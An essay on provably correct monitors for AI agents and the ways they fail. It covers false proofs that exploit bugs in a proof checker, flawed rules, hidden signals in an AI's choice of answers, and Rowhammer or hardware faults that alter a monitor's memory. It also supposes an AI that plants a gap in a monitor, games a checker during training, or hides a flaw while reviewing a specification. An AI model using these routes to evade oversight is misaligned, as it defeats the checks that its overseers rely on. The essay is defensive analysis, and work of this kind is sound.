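Suppose people prove a monitor correct before anyone switches the agent on, and the agent can't alter the monitor or the proof. seL4's original proof was like this. A bug in the proof checker's kernel would then matter only if the people writing the proof triggered it by accident and so "proved" something false about a flawed monitor. That is unlikely, since Lean's developers say that all three of the August bugs needed a deliberately constructed input and would not come up in ordinary work. More important, the agent's ability can't affect whether this happened, because the proof was finished before the agent ran. If someone later finds a bug in the checker,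 people can also fix it and recheck the old proof. A figure like the 0.1% used earlier for the checker and compiler seems reasonable here, if anything a little high.

The risk is greater if an AI wrote the proof, especially if that AI may share the agent's aims or might even be the same model. It could write a monitor with a gap and a false proof that there is no gap. If the proof exploits a bug in the proof checker's kernel, every later check with that kernel would accept it too. I doubt many people would look for a flaw, because they would want the monitor to work, whereas a false disproof of a famous conjecture would at least attract suspicious experts.

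AI-written proofs are becoming normal because they remove most of the cost of verification. De Moura told Superinteressante, in *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, that verifying a program used to cost ten times as much as building it, which is close to the ratio for seL4. In the 2025 vericoding benchmark, models already wrote both the program and the proof for most of the Dafny specifications. They did better at verifying existing programs, where Tegmark reported that the success rate rose from 68% to 96% within a year. His group was also using such tools to verify the messaging app Signal.

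Those figures are now old. By July 2026 Leanstral 1.5, a model that is free to download, had solved 587 of 672 problems from the Putnam, a hard university competition, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks*. It had also found five previously unknown bugs in 57 public software projects. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that Anthropic, OpenAI and several start-ups want to verify the world's software this way.

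The proofs are also far too long for people to read, so only the checker examines them. *Autotranslation of Logical Foundations from Rocq to Lean* (Gross, 2026) announced an AI translation of 1,276 theorem statements that came to about 60,000 lines of Lean, with another 720,000 lines of Rocq to prove the translation faithful. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with Claude in November runs to roughly 17 million lines.

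AI had its highest success rate in the benchmark with Dafny, which also checked the AI-written proofs for PocketFlow. But Dafny does not have the kind of small kernel described above. It translates a program into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver, and the user has to trust both the translator and the solver, which are large programs. This makes Dafny one of the harder tools to defend against an AI that tries to cheat.

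A monitor is most exposed if it accepts proofs from the agent at run time. One example is the earlier option of running the agent's programs on a second computer if they come with a proof that they delete nothing. An agent that knows of a bug in the checker's kernel can attach a false proof to a program that deletes everything. Limiting the number of attempts would not help much, because Lean and most other checkers are public. An agent with a compiler can test proofs on its own copy and submit only the one that works.

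### Would a model look for such bugs?

A model can learn to cheat a proof checker without being hostile. AI companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever passes an automatic test, and Lean is a convenient test. If an attempt happens to exploit a bug in Lean's kernel, training rewards it like any other success.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a bet between two specialists, Max and Thomas, who both expect models to try to get false proofs accepted but disagree about whether people will notice. Max wins $256 if, within a year, an AI-generated proof of a significant result passes Lean's recommended checks and survives at least 48 hours of discussion by two or more experienced Lean programmers before somebody finds the flaw. Max argues that training models to produce proofs reliably leads to cheating and that models are improving fast. He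 also notes that it is unclear whether OpenAI's models found their Lean bugs because someone told them to look or while cheating in training.

Thomas, who reviews Lean code professionally, thinks a false proof is brittle because it has to look normal however an expert inspects it. The faulty data type in the Collatz "disproof" did not look normal when written out as ordinary source code, where it produced an error before reaching the kernel. I find his argument fairly convincing for a celebrated theorem that many experts will examine, but less reassuring for the thousandth routine proof about a company's software, which nobody would examine as closely.

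### Checking in a separate process

A Lean proof file can contain programs that run while Lean reads it. If they run in the same process as the kernel, they may be able to interfere with the kernel's memory or change what the text of a theorem means. Lean's developers therefore provide a tool called *comparator* for proofs from people or models the user doesn't trust. According to Lean's manual, comparator builds the proof inside a sandbox and exports it as plain data. Then, outside the sandbox, it feeds that data to the kernel and confirms that the theorem proved is the one the user asked for.

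This stopped the bug that Hulin found, which worked only from inside the kernel's process. It did not stop the Collatz bug, because the attack was the proof itself, which survived the export, as Lean acknowledged in its notice of 28 July 2026. The method also relies on the sandbox and on the user having stated the right theorem.

### Using several checkers

Lean's manual recommends combining comparator with independent checkers, and calls the combination the "gold standard". Many such checkers now exist. Lean (2026) lists versions of the kernel written in C++, Rust and Lean itself, along with a public site that runs them all on the same tests. When two of them disagree, at least one has a bug or a limitation worth investigating. But users have to opt in, and the example configuration that Lean publishes for comparator has the second checker switched off.

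How much a second checker adds depends on where the false proofs come from. Suppose first that they are honest mistakes, and that each checker wrongly accepts one mistaken proof in 1,000. If the two checkers fail independently, both accept the same mistake with probability

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

An attacker does not submit mistakes at random. It looks for one proof that both checkers accept, so the relevant question is whether each checker has any bug the attacker can find. Say the chance is 30% for one checker and 20% for the other. Even if the bugs arise independently, and assuming the attacker can always fit two bugs into one proof, the chance of success is

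0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

That is much lower than 30%, but 60,000 times higher than one in a million. Kumar's proof exploited two bugs at once. An updated nanoda would have rejected it, which shows why users need current versions.

The bugs may not arise independently either. Programmers who write a second kernel often read the first one, and they find the same parts of the logic confusing. If there is a 10% chance that the checkers share a mistake, and the figures above apply otherwise, the attacker's chance of success is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.06, or 15.4%, and most of that comes from the shared mistake. In August, Lean (2026) reported a case of this, in which nanoda accepted the same false proof about propositions as the official kernel. The checker written in Lean, lean4lean, seems not to have had that bug, but it did have the data-type bug from July, because its developers had ported that part from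 the official kernel.

A list of checkers can therefore look more diverse than it is. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes an experimental checker that began as a copy of nanoda, so where the two share code, using both offers little more protection than using one. Another checker, kiota, was written from scratch. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* reports that it rejected 95 of 97 bad proofs, accepted 147 of 150 good ones, and declined to judge the other five, including the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. Declining is harmless if the monitor treats "no answer" as a refusal. But the bad proofs test for errors that somebody has already thought of, so even a perfect score would not rule out unknown bugs.

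### Verified checkers and simpler logics

Another remedy is to prove the checker itself correct. This could be circular, since a faulty checker might accept a false proof that it has no faults. *A self-verifying theorem prover* addresses this by building the checker in stages. The Level 1 checker accepts only the most primitive steps and is simple enough for people to establish its soundness by reading it and reasoning about it informally. Each higher level accepts more powerful steps, which make proofs shorter, and Level 11 resembles a simplified version of a working theorem prover. Proofs establish that the higher levels are sound, so trust in them rests on Level 1.

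Lean's community is working on proving lean4lean correct, but one of the last unproven parts is its handling of *nested* data types, where the Collatz bug was. More fundamentally, proving a checker correct requires a precise description of the logic it should implement, and Thomas complains that Lean's logic is still defined partly by whatever the kernel accepts. Candle, a verified checker that Kumar co-wrote, avoids this problem by implementing a different, simpler logic. The bug was real, though Kumar had something to gain from making Lean look bad, since he published the false disproof while launching a company that uses Candle.

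A simpler logic leaves less to get wrong in the checker. The 300-line Metamath checker that Tegmark and Omohundro describe is an extreme case. Proofs in a simpler logic are longer and more laborious for people to write, but this matters less when an AI writes them. Lean users can get some of the benefit without giving up Lean. Joachim Breitner's tool lean-inductive-models takes steps towards translating Lean's complicated data types into simpler forms that a smaller checker could validate. It caught both of the false proofs that an OpenAI agent built from the bug in the store of comparisons.

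A simple logic would be enough for the monitor in the running example. The proof that the monitor keeps to its policy uses induction on the number of requests, a few cases and some whole-number arithmetic. A company that has an AI write this proof could require a format that allows only these, and refuse any file that uses nested data types or compiled code. The AI would then be unable to exploit at least one of the five bugs in the table, the one from 28 July, however much it knew about Lean.

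## What if the rules the monitor enforces are the wrong rules?

A monitor enforces the rules it is given even when they are mistaken, so an agent may be able to do harm without breaking any of them. A formal rule may mean something its author did not intend. The rule may be right, but the mathematical model may leave out part of the system. Or the policy may permit a series of actions that are harmless individually but cause harm in combination.

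### A rule that means something else

In the running example, the agent may read files in the project folder. Suppose the folder is "/project", and the specification permits a read whenever the file's full name starts with those eight characters. This rule covers every file in the folder, but it also covers the files in another company folder, "/project-payroll", so the monitor lets the agent read everyone's salary.

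The earlier proof about this monitor still holds if the rules are wrong, because no step of it used the definition of "permitted". It would hold even if the specification permitted every request. Better programming would not fix the rules, because the code already does what the specification requires.

Adding a slash, so that the rule compares names with "/project/", fixes this mistake. But a hard link, like those in the Tether tests, could still give a payroll file a second name inside the project folder. So a correctly worded rule may still fail because the specification's model of the file system is too simple.

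### The Wi-Fi handshake

Experts can overlook a gap of this kind for years. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) showed that someone within radio range could defeat part of the protection in WPA2, the security standard for Wi-Fi. The flaw was in the *handshake*, the exchange of messages that sets up a protected connection. The handshake was 14 years old, and other researchers had proved it secure. Until then, the only known attacks on it were attempts to guess the password (Vanhoef, 2017).

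In WPA2, the device and the network's access point first use the handshake to agree on a secret key. They then encrypt each packet of data by combining it with a *keystream*, a string of random-looking bits computed from the key and a packet number. The packet number goes up by one each time, so no two packets should use the same keystream.

Reusing a keystream is dangerous because it cancels out. Write *p*₁ and *p*₂ for two packets, *k* for the keystream and ⊕ for adding bits without carrying. If both packets use *k*, an eavesdropper sees

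*c*₁ = *p*₁ ⊕ *k* and *c*₂ = *p*₂ ⊕ *k*, and can compute *c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ = *p*₁ ⊕ *p*₂.

The key has dropped out. Anyone who can guess the contents of one packet can now work out the other.

The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) what researchers had and had not proved about Wi-Fi security. A 2005 proof established that the handshake produces a secret key even if an attacker tampers with the messages, and Green thinks that proof is correct. Other proofs established that the encryption is secure provided packet numbers never repeat. But if the access point does not receive confirmation that the handshake has finished, it resends one of its messages. The device then reinstalls the same key, which resets the packet number to zero. An attacker can cause this by interfering with the messages. The key stays secret, but packet numbers can repeat, so the proofs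 about the encryption no longer apply.

Nobody seems to have looked closely at the two parts together. Green partly blames the standard, which did not formally describe the states a device goes through during the handshake and was hard for outside researchers to obtain. Researchers have since built a model that includes the handshake, the packet numbers and the encryption. The attack appears in that model, and they proved that suitable countermeasures remove it. The proof was useful because Vanhoef and Piessens had already found ways around the first countermeasures they proposed.

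The running example has a similar gap. Its model starts once, with the step counter at 0, and the counter never goes down. A real monitor may restart after a crash or a power cut. If it keeps the counter in ordinary memory, each restart gives the agent another 1,000 steps, so an agent that can make the monitor crash has no step limit. The theorem about the counter is still true of the model because the model doesn't include restarts.

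### Harmless steps that add up

Suppose the agent is researching why staff miss work, and the project folder records how many sick days each employee took. To keep individual records private, the company replaces free-text reports with a tool that sends averages. The agent names a group of employees, the tool computes their average, and the monitor checks that the group has at least five members.

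The agent reports that a team of ten took 6 sick days each on average. It then reports an average of 4 days for the same team without Maria. Anyone who reads both reports can work out that Maria took

10 × 6 − 9 × 4 = 24 days.

Both reports obey the rule. The company could tighten it by requiring any two groups to differ by at least five people, but the agent could get around that with three reports: one on a group of five, one on a separate group of five, and one on all ten plus Maria. Each pair of groups differs by at least six people, yet subtracting the first two totals from the third leaves Maria's figure.

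A better rule has the monitor treat each total reported so far as an equation and refuse a new report if adding its equation would determine any one person's figure. The monitor can do this because it is routine linear algebra and always finishes. But the rule still misses some disclosures. An average of 0 reveals that everyone in the group took no sick days, because nobody can take fewer. A reader who knows four people's figures can also subtract them from the total for a group of five to get the fifth. To prevent that second kind of disclosure, the designers would have to specify what every reader already knows.

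### The PocketFlow ablation

AI can introduce such errors too if it writes the specification. In Moon and Varshney's trial on PocketFlow, the small agent framework described earlier, Claude models derived the safety rules from a template with places to record which files the agent had read, which tools it had called and how many steps it had taken. The model deriving the rules couldn't see PocketFlow's code. To measure how much this helped, the researchers also ran an *ablation*, a test with one component removed, in which the model could see the code.

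This made little difference for the workflow that reads files, because the template fitted the task. The model that saw the code only added a few details, such as comments quoting lines from it.

The other workflow retrieved documents to answer questions, and the template had no place to record that. Without the code, the model used one of the template's existing fields as a stand-in, so the safety rule still applied to something. With the code, the model recognised that the field did not fit and left it empty. The rule then had the form

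for every *x* in *L*, *x* is allowed,

where the list *L* was always empty. Such a rule is true whatever the agent does. Logicians call this *vacuous* truth, and "every unicorn in this office has a security pass" is true for the same reason.

Dafny, the program that checked the proofs, accepted this one, and the specification also passed all three of the researchers' quality checks, or "gates". One gate required the files to be well formed. The other two were the tests described earlier, which deliberately damaged proofs, but only in the part that connects the program to its model. The empty rule was among the consequences drawn from that connection, which none of the gates tested. Moon and Varshney propose another check, that each rule's list can contain something when the system runs.

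Four runs on two workflows are too few to show how often this happens. The model had no suitable place to put the information and did not appear to be trying to weaken the rule. An AI that was trying to weaken the monitor could produce the same result deliberately, and it would look like an accidental mismatch.

### How people test a specification

Moon and Varshney propose a *vacuity check*, which looks for rules that hold for a trivial reason. The claim proved about the running example needs one, because a monitor that refuses every request would satisfy the claim by keeping *H*, the list of requests that have run, empty. To exclude such a monitor, a designer can require a proof that some sequence of requests lets the agent read a project file. This catches rules that constrain nothing, but not the "/project" mistake, since that monitor does let the agent read project files.

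*Mutation testing* deliberately makes the monitor worse and checks whether the proof then fails. If the proof still succeeds, the claim does not cover the change. Suppose we alter the running example so that refused requests no longer count toward the limit of 1,000. The claim was that every request in *H* is permitted and that the length of *H* is at most *n*, which is at most 1,000. A refusal now changes neither *H* nor *n*, so the claim still holds. But the agent can now test the monitor with forbidden requests for as long as it likes, which the limit was supposed to prevent.

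So the claim proved earlier was too weak. If *m* is the number of requests the agent has made, a stronger claim adds that

*n* = min(*m*, 1,000).

The original rules satisfy this, because every request adds one to *n* until it reaches 1,000. The altered rules violate it at the first refusal, when *m* is 1 and *n* is still 0. Mutation testing finds weaknesses like this one only if a person or program tries the right change.

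Another approach is to have two people write the specification separately, then use a prover to search for a request that one version permits and the other refuses. If one person wrote "/project" and the other "/project/", the prover will find a request for a file in the payroll folder. The method does not help if both people make the same mistake. For example, two teams who each divided WPA2 into a handshake and an encryption method could easily both have left out the step that installs the key.

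Designers can also write down what they expect the rules to imply and try to prove it. In the running example, the policy should imply that no permitted request reads a payroll file, and trying to prove this would immediately expose the "/project" mistake. Tools for this are becoming ordinary products. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) presents a verifier for CEL, a language for writing access rules. The verifier can determine whether any combination of inputs lets an unapproved request through, and whether an AI-rewritten policy still behaves like the original. NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in sandboxes, includes a "policy prover" that checks what permissions a policy actually grants.

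Of the four tests, this is probably the most useful for a company's own rules, because the people who know what must not happen can state it without understanding the whole specification. But it depends on someone thinking of the right consequence, and a team that had forgotten about the payroll folder would not have asked about it.

All of these methods examine only the model. None would reveal that restarting the monitor resets its counter, because the model doesn't include restarts. To find that out, someone has to crash the real monitor and see what happens, or ask its engineers what the model leaves out.

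### How much can people specify?

A larger dispute concerns rules about the physical world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed placing three components between a powerful AI and the world. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's output, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the output meets the specification according to the model, or gives an upper bound on the probability that it does not. The monitor in the running example could be a very simple case of this design, with a world model that contains only files, tools and a counter.

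Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that formal guarantees apply to a simplified model of the world and not to the world itself. In his example, the Perseverance Mars lander, engineers had verified that the onboard software was free of internal bugs, but nobody had proved that the craft would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the software. Dickson did not expect to see provably safe DNA synthesisers, drones guaranteed never to hurt anyone or chatbots proven never to misinform. AI might soon be good at writing proofs, but Dickson thought the modelling and specification that come first were harder.

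Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, made a similar case in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds argued that a world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality. The talk's main example was Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal for DNA synthesisers. Hatfield-Dodds estimated that proving a piece of DNA is safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists do not know what much of our own genetic material does.

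Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replied to both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, and Omohundro joined the discussion below the essay. Omohundro wrote that under the DNA proposal, a biosafety board would draw up a list of approved sequences and the synthesiser would refuse anything else. The proposal had never involved a machine working out which sequences are safe. Omohundro added that engineers can design systems to be simple enough to verify, rather than having to verify whatever exists. Chip designers already do this by following rules that make a circuit's behaviour predictable. Omohundro also thinks critics have the argument backwards. Although a proof does not make safety easy, a complex system without one probably has holes that powerful AI will find.

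The approved list answers Hatfield-Dodds's objection by changing the rule to "make only sequences on this list", which is as easy to specify as "read only files in this folder". The board still has to judge whether everything on the list is harmless, alone or in combination, and no proof covers that judgement. Researchers also can't make a new sequence until the board approves it.

Ammann also defends some rules about results. A model does not need to predict exactly what will happen as long as it errs on the safe side. If engineers can prove that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, they don't need to know whether it will be 20 or 40. Computer scientists call such a model a *sound overapproximation* because it includes everything that could happen and possibly some things that could not.

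For viruses, Ammann suggests comparing each protein the virus makes with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus into a cell, it cannot infect anyone, and no one has to simulate a whole body to check. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann concedes that the larger defence system built on it is beyond current capabilities. The rule is also narrower than the goal of preventing harm to people, since a virus that kills crops would pass.

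Ammann also limits the proposal to domains that scientists understand well and that are not chaotic, such as electricity grids and supply chains. It does not suit chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and it is not meant for an AI that could discover and exploit new physics by reasoning alone. Some guarantees would be limits on a probability, such as at most a 1% chance of overheating.

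Engineers can make the proof easier by keeping a simple backup controller ready. They then only have to prove, repeatedly, that the AI's next few actions will leave a power grid in a state from which the backup can take over, rather than prove that the AI will run the grid safely for a year. Another program checks for signs that the real grid is departing from the model.

Hatfield-Dodds called the proposal "vaporware", meaning a product advertised but never delivered. In a comment on Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of AI in general to argue that it is important. That criticism seems fair. Hatfield-Dodds also argued that watching for departures from the model would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. This is less convincing, because the guarantee holds only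 while the model is accurate, and people would learn that the model was no longer accurate by watching the system.

For a monitor, the main lesson is that the critics' best examples all involve rules about outcomes:

| Rule | What the specification has to model |
|---|---|
| This DNA will not harm anyone | Human biology, and how people might use the DNA |
| This drone will never hurt anyone | Weather, mechanical wear and the movements of bystanders |
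| This chatbot will never misinform | The meaning of language, the facts and what readers will infer |
| The agent reads only files in this folder | How the computer names and finds files |
| The agent contacts only these two addresses | How the computer sends network messages |

People designed file systems and networks and can look up how they are supposed to work, whereas biologists have to discover how a cell works. Both critics accept this much. Dickson did not dispute the proof about the lander's software, and Hatfield-Dodds is broadly in favour of using AI to write verified tools. The objection can still apply to narrow rules. WPA2 was a human design with a written standard, yet its proofs left out the step that mattered. But once researchers learned of the missing step, they could add it to the model and prove the repaired version secure, which nobody can yet do for human biology.

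### What a narrow rule costs

Moon and Varshney find that their guarantee is strongest when the agent can take few kinds of action. A company can therefore make its monitor safer by restricting what the agent can do, at the extreme limiting it to a single yes-or-no answer.

A yes-or-no answer carries one *bit*, the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely options. People could still use the agent to check existing work, such as by asking whether a bridge design meets the building code, but they could not get it to write much. A 1,000-line program with 40 characters to a line contains about 263,000 bits if the agent can choose freely among the 95 characters on a standard keyboard, so extracting it would take about that many questions. The agent would still have chosen every character of the program.

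Ammann describes a way to get longer answers without giving the agent more choice. The agent must prove that its answer is correct and that no other answer is. It can then decide only whether to answer, which is one bit however long the answer is. Suppose the task is to factor 91 and give the smaller factor first. The only correct answer is 7 and 13. If the agent could give the factors in either order, it could use the order to send a hidden signal. The monitor must also withhold the proof, because a proof can take many forms and the agent could hide a message in its choice among them.

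Few tasks have a single correct answer. Thousands of different programs can sort a list, and a company may have many equally good delivery schedules. Designers can sometimes make the answer unique by asking for the solution that comes first alphabetically, but then the agent has to prove that no earlier solution exists, which may be much harder than solving the original problem. As a fallback, Ammann proposes limiting how many bits the agent can convey through its choice of solution.

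The table gives the most an agent can choose in one use of several kinds of output:

| Output | Agent's choice | Work that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit | Checking designs, claims and programs that people supply |
| A proven, unique answer or none | 1 bit | Factoring and other exactly stated problems |
| Ten six-digit numbers | About 199 bits | Forecasts, estimates and settings for machines |
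| A report of 3,000 characters | About 20,000 bits | Most written analysis |
| Code that the agent writes and runs | Depends on what the code can reach | Most software work and many experiments |

Bits measure how much the agent can choose, but even one bit could kill people if it is a false "yes" to "Is this reactor safe to restart?" A proof would prevent this only if "safe" had a good formal definition, so the difficulty with outcomes applies here too. A report can also do harm by persuading its reader, and guarding against that falls more to the people who receive it than to the monitor.

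An agent that can write and run code can do most of what makes current agents valuable. Rules about which tools it may use achieve little, because code can imitate many other tools. The designers have to control what the code can reach. In OpenShell, as NVIDIA describes it, a supervisor outside the agent's sandbox checks network requests. For some types of traffic, it can let the agent read from a service while blocking writes. It also keeps the real passwords out of the sandbox and adds them only to requests that have passed its checks.

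This allows a lot of useful work. An agent could write a program, test it thousands of times inside the sandbox and read documentation online. But a request to read something also carries information out, because the agent chooses what to search for. As with a program sent in a report, the monitor cannot check what the finished program does once the company runs it on another computer. Keeping the program in the sandbox forever would be safer, but would make it much less useful to the company.

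Omohundro hopes to avoid this trade-off, arguing that any problem people want solved could go to an AI that takes formal problem statements and returns only solutions with proofs. That seems right for chip layouts and cryptographic code, but it is hard to see how it would work for a marketing plan or a medical diagnosis, which have no formal definition of success. One commenter on Ammann's essay asked what fraction of economically valuable work would qualify if answers had to be provably correct and unique. Nobody seems to have a good estimate. Ammann's answer to the general worry is that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of tasks.

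Hatfield-Dodds raises a further problem with restricting an AI to answering questions. Someone can ask it which action a robot should take next, have a short program carry out the answer, and repeat. The result is an agent, even though the AI only answers questions. This would also work with yes-or-no answers, but more slowly. A limit on what the monitor lets out therefore needs a matching limit on what people connect to that output. A company whose competitors have looser limits will be tempted to relax both.

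### Does a more capable agent make a mistake in the rules worse?

A more capable agent is more likely to find the mistakes in a specification, just as it could work out which file crashes lean-zip instead of guessing, though it doesn't add new mistakes once people have finalized the specification. Moon and Varshney are right that a mismatch between the specification and the running system does not grow with the model's capability, but the agent's chance of finding the mismatch does. The WPA2 flaw lasted 14 years because human experts overlooked it, and a better searcher might have found it in an afternoon.

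Policies that permit a harmful series of actions are a worse problem, because a rule that is adequate for one agent can be inadequate for a more capable one. If an agent has ten permitted actions and can take 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. A weak agent will explore very few of them, and its designers may reasonably conclude from experience that the permitted actions are harmless. A stronger agent could find a damaging sequence that neither they nor any earlier agent had thought of. The designers would have been relying on the weaker agent's limitations without having written that assumption down. So people who apply a monitor's existing policy to a much more capable agent need to review the policy again, even if the code and the proof haven't changed.

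Ammann suggests that designers use narrow AI systems to search a specification for surprising implications and counterexamples, while people keep control of the text. Designers have the advantage of going first, so they can correct whatever they find before the agent starts. Using the agent itself, or a close copy, as the reviewer is risky. If it reported nine mistakes and concealed a tenth, the specification would look better than before, but only the agent would know how to get around it.

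## What happens when the hardware does not behave as the proof assumes?

If a stored bit changes or a processor miscalculates, the proof no longer describes the machine, and a monitor with correct code and the right rules may still let a forbidden action through. Random faults rarely let one through, but faults that the agent's own programs can cause are more dangerous, especially if the agent and the monitor share memory chips.

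### When a stored bit changes

In the running example, the computer stores the step counter *n* as a binary number. After 1,000 requests it reads 1111101000, and the monitor refuses all further requests. If the first digit changes from 1 to 0, the counter reads 488 and the agent gets another 512 requests.

Each of the three cases in the proof by induction began with a request from the agent. No case covered *n* changing by itself, because in the model only the monitor changes *n*. The proof is still valid for the model, but it no longer applies to this machine. Memory also holds the monitor's code and the tables that record which memory each program may use. One wrong entry in those tables could let the agent write to the monitor's memory.

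A processor can also fail while the memory is intact. The monitor checks whether *n* is below 1,000 by having the processor compare the two numbers. According to the manual, the result should be false when *n* is 1,000, but a defective processor may occasionally return true.

Radiation, ageing and manufacturing defects cause faults at a rate that does not depend on the agent. Software can cause other faults, at a rate that depends on which programs the agent runs and how well it understands the hardware.

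### How often random faults occur

*DRAM Errors in the Wild* (Schroeder and Pinheiro, 2009) reports 25,000 to 70,000 errors per billion hours per megabit in the memory of Google's servers over two and a half years. At that rate, a monitor that depends on one megabyte of memory would have two to five memory errors a year.

That average is misleading, because one broken cell can cause an error every time the computer reads it, and most modules have no errors. In Google's servers, just over 8% of modules had errors in a given year. At Facebook, 1% of servers accounted for 97.8% of correctable errors, according to *Errors in Flash-Memory-Based Solid-State Drives* (2017).

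Distinct faults are a better basis for an estimate. Beigi, Cao and colleagues (2024) corrected their earlier study of DDR4, the previous generation of computer memory. They report 72 faults per billion hours for one manufacturer's chips and 96 for another's. About 77% of the faults affected a single bit.

The expected number of breaches per year is the number of faults per bit per year, times the number of bits the monitor depends on, times the share of faults that would open a gap. The worse manufacturer's chips had 73.5 single-bit faults per billion hours. If each chip stores 8 gigabits, that is about 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ faults per bit per year. Suppose the monitor depends on one megabyte, or 8.4 million bits, and that 1% of faults open a gap while the rest cause a crash or do no harm. Then the estimate is

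7.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 8.4 × 10⁶ × 0.01 ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁹,

or one breach in about 160 million years. The 1% is a guess, but even if every fault opened a gap, the figure would be one in 1.6 million years.

Faults that damage many bits at once are rarer, but each one is more likely to hit the monitor. A pessimistic estimate can assume that every such fault in an 18-chip module hits it.

Processors may be a bigger problem than memory. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about one in 1,000 chips in Google's data centres sometimes gives wrong results without warning. The median defective processor produced 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of testing, or about seven a year.

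| Type of fault | Expected faults per year | Expected breaches per year, if 1% open a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Single-bit memory fault in the monitor's megabyte | 0.0000006 | 1 in 160 million |
| Larger memory fault, if all of them hit the monitor | 0.0036 | 1 in 28,000 |
| Wrong result from a processor chosen at random | 0.0072 | 1 in 14,000 |

These add up to about 0.01% a year, far below the 2% used earlier to illustrate the chance of a hardware failure. The processor figure is an average over many good chips and a few bad ones. A company that ran its monitor on a bad one would face a risk of about 7% a year, so it is worth testing the chip thoroughly and continuing to test it. In one of Google's server fleets, tests before deployment caught only 12% of the defective machines that Google eventually found.

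*Error correction* reduces the memory risk further by storing a few extra bits with each block of data and using them to repair mistakes. The common form repairs one wrong bit per block and detects two. In the data from Beigi and colleagues, it handles all the single-bit faults but not the larger ones. A stronger form called Chipkill can repair the data even if a whole chip fails. *DRAM Errors and Cosmic Rays* (Boixaderas, Bartolome and colleagues, 2024) reports 4.5 million corrected errors and only 71 uncorrected ones over two years on a supercomputer with Chipkill and more than 25,000 memory modules.

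Boixaderas and colleagues also looked for a link between memory errors and cosmic rays, a commonly suspected cause, and found none. Their two machines were near sea level, where there is little radiation. *Single Event Effects Assessment of UltraScale+ MPSoC Systems under Atmospheric Radiation* (2023) gives an average of one flipped bit every 75 years in New York for the memory in one type of programmable chip, but one every 1.8 months on an aircraft at 40,000 feet.

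Some hardware faults arise at random but become more predictable once they exist. Meta's engineers found hundreds of processors with silent errors, and *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) describes such errors as repeatable. If the agent can run programs on the same processor as the monitor, it might learn which calculations that processor gets wrong. It could then be much better than chance at finding a use for the defect.

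### Rowhammer

Main memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the memory regularly refreshes every row. Reading a row slightly disturbs the charge in the rows next to it. If a program accesses the same row often enough between refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip. This is called *Rowhammer*.

A program can carry out a Rowhammer attack by accessing only memory that it is allowed to use. seL4's integrity theorem rules out one compartment writing to another's memory without permission, but Rowhammer involves no such write. The agent could therefore follow every rule in the specification and still change the monitor's data.

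Researchers first published the effect in 2014. *Thunderhammer* (Dumitru, Kennell and colleagues, 2025) recounts that others later produced it with JavaScript in a web browser and over a network. DDR4 memory came with a defence that refreshes the rows next to heavily used ones, but attackers refined their methods and overcame it, according to MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues security weaknesses. One attack on DDR4 flipped up to 550,000 bits per gigabyte. At that rate, the monitor's megabyte would contain about 540 bits that software can flip. If 1% of those bits would each open a gap when flipped, the agent could use any one of about five.

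DDR5, the current generation, looked much safer at first. In 2024 researchers could flip bits in only one of ten DDR5 modules. *TFL* (2026) attributes this to better defences around the memory cells, since the cells were no sturdier. In September 2025 a team from ETH Zürich and Google announced Phoenix, an attack that gets past those defences (Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues 2026, *Phoenix*). It let an ordinary program take full control of a standard desktop computer with DDR5, which Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes as a first.

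The error correction built into DDR5 chips did not stop the Phoenix Rowhammer attack. Refreshing the memory three times as often stopped it, according to The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025), but nobody can update the chips already in use. According to Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities*, the researchers tested 15 modules, all from SK Hynix, on one type of AMD computer, so it is unclear how other modules would fare.

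Progress was even faster on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. *GPUHammer* (July 2025) reported eight flipped bits on NVIDIA's A6000, or about 16 per gigabyte, and none on two other GPUs. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, September 2026) reported 114,488 per gigabyte on the same model. The number rose because researchers understood the hardware better, not because the hardware had become weaker. After 14 months, an estimate of the risk based on the first result would have been wrong by a factor of about 7,000. An agent better than its designers at research could cause the same kind of surprise.

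NVIDIA's main advice had been to turn on error correction, which had stopped every earlier attack on GPU memory. Across four types of GPU, Lin and colleagues found 387 blocks in which they could flip two bits and two blocks in which they could flip three. The hardware raises an alarm when two bits are wrong, but three wrong bits can look like a different, single-bit error, so it makes the wrong correction and gives no warning.

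With error correction on, the researchers caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on an A6000, and each one made the GPU unusable until someone reset it. They also used a silent error to take full control of the host computer, starting from a program with no special privileges.

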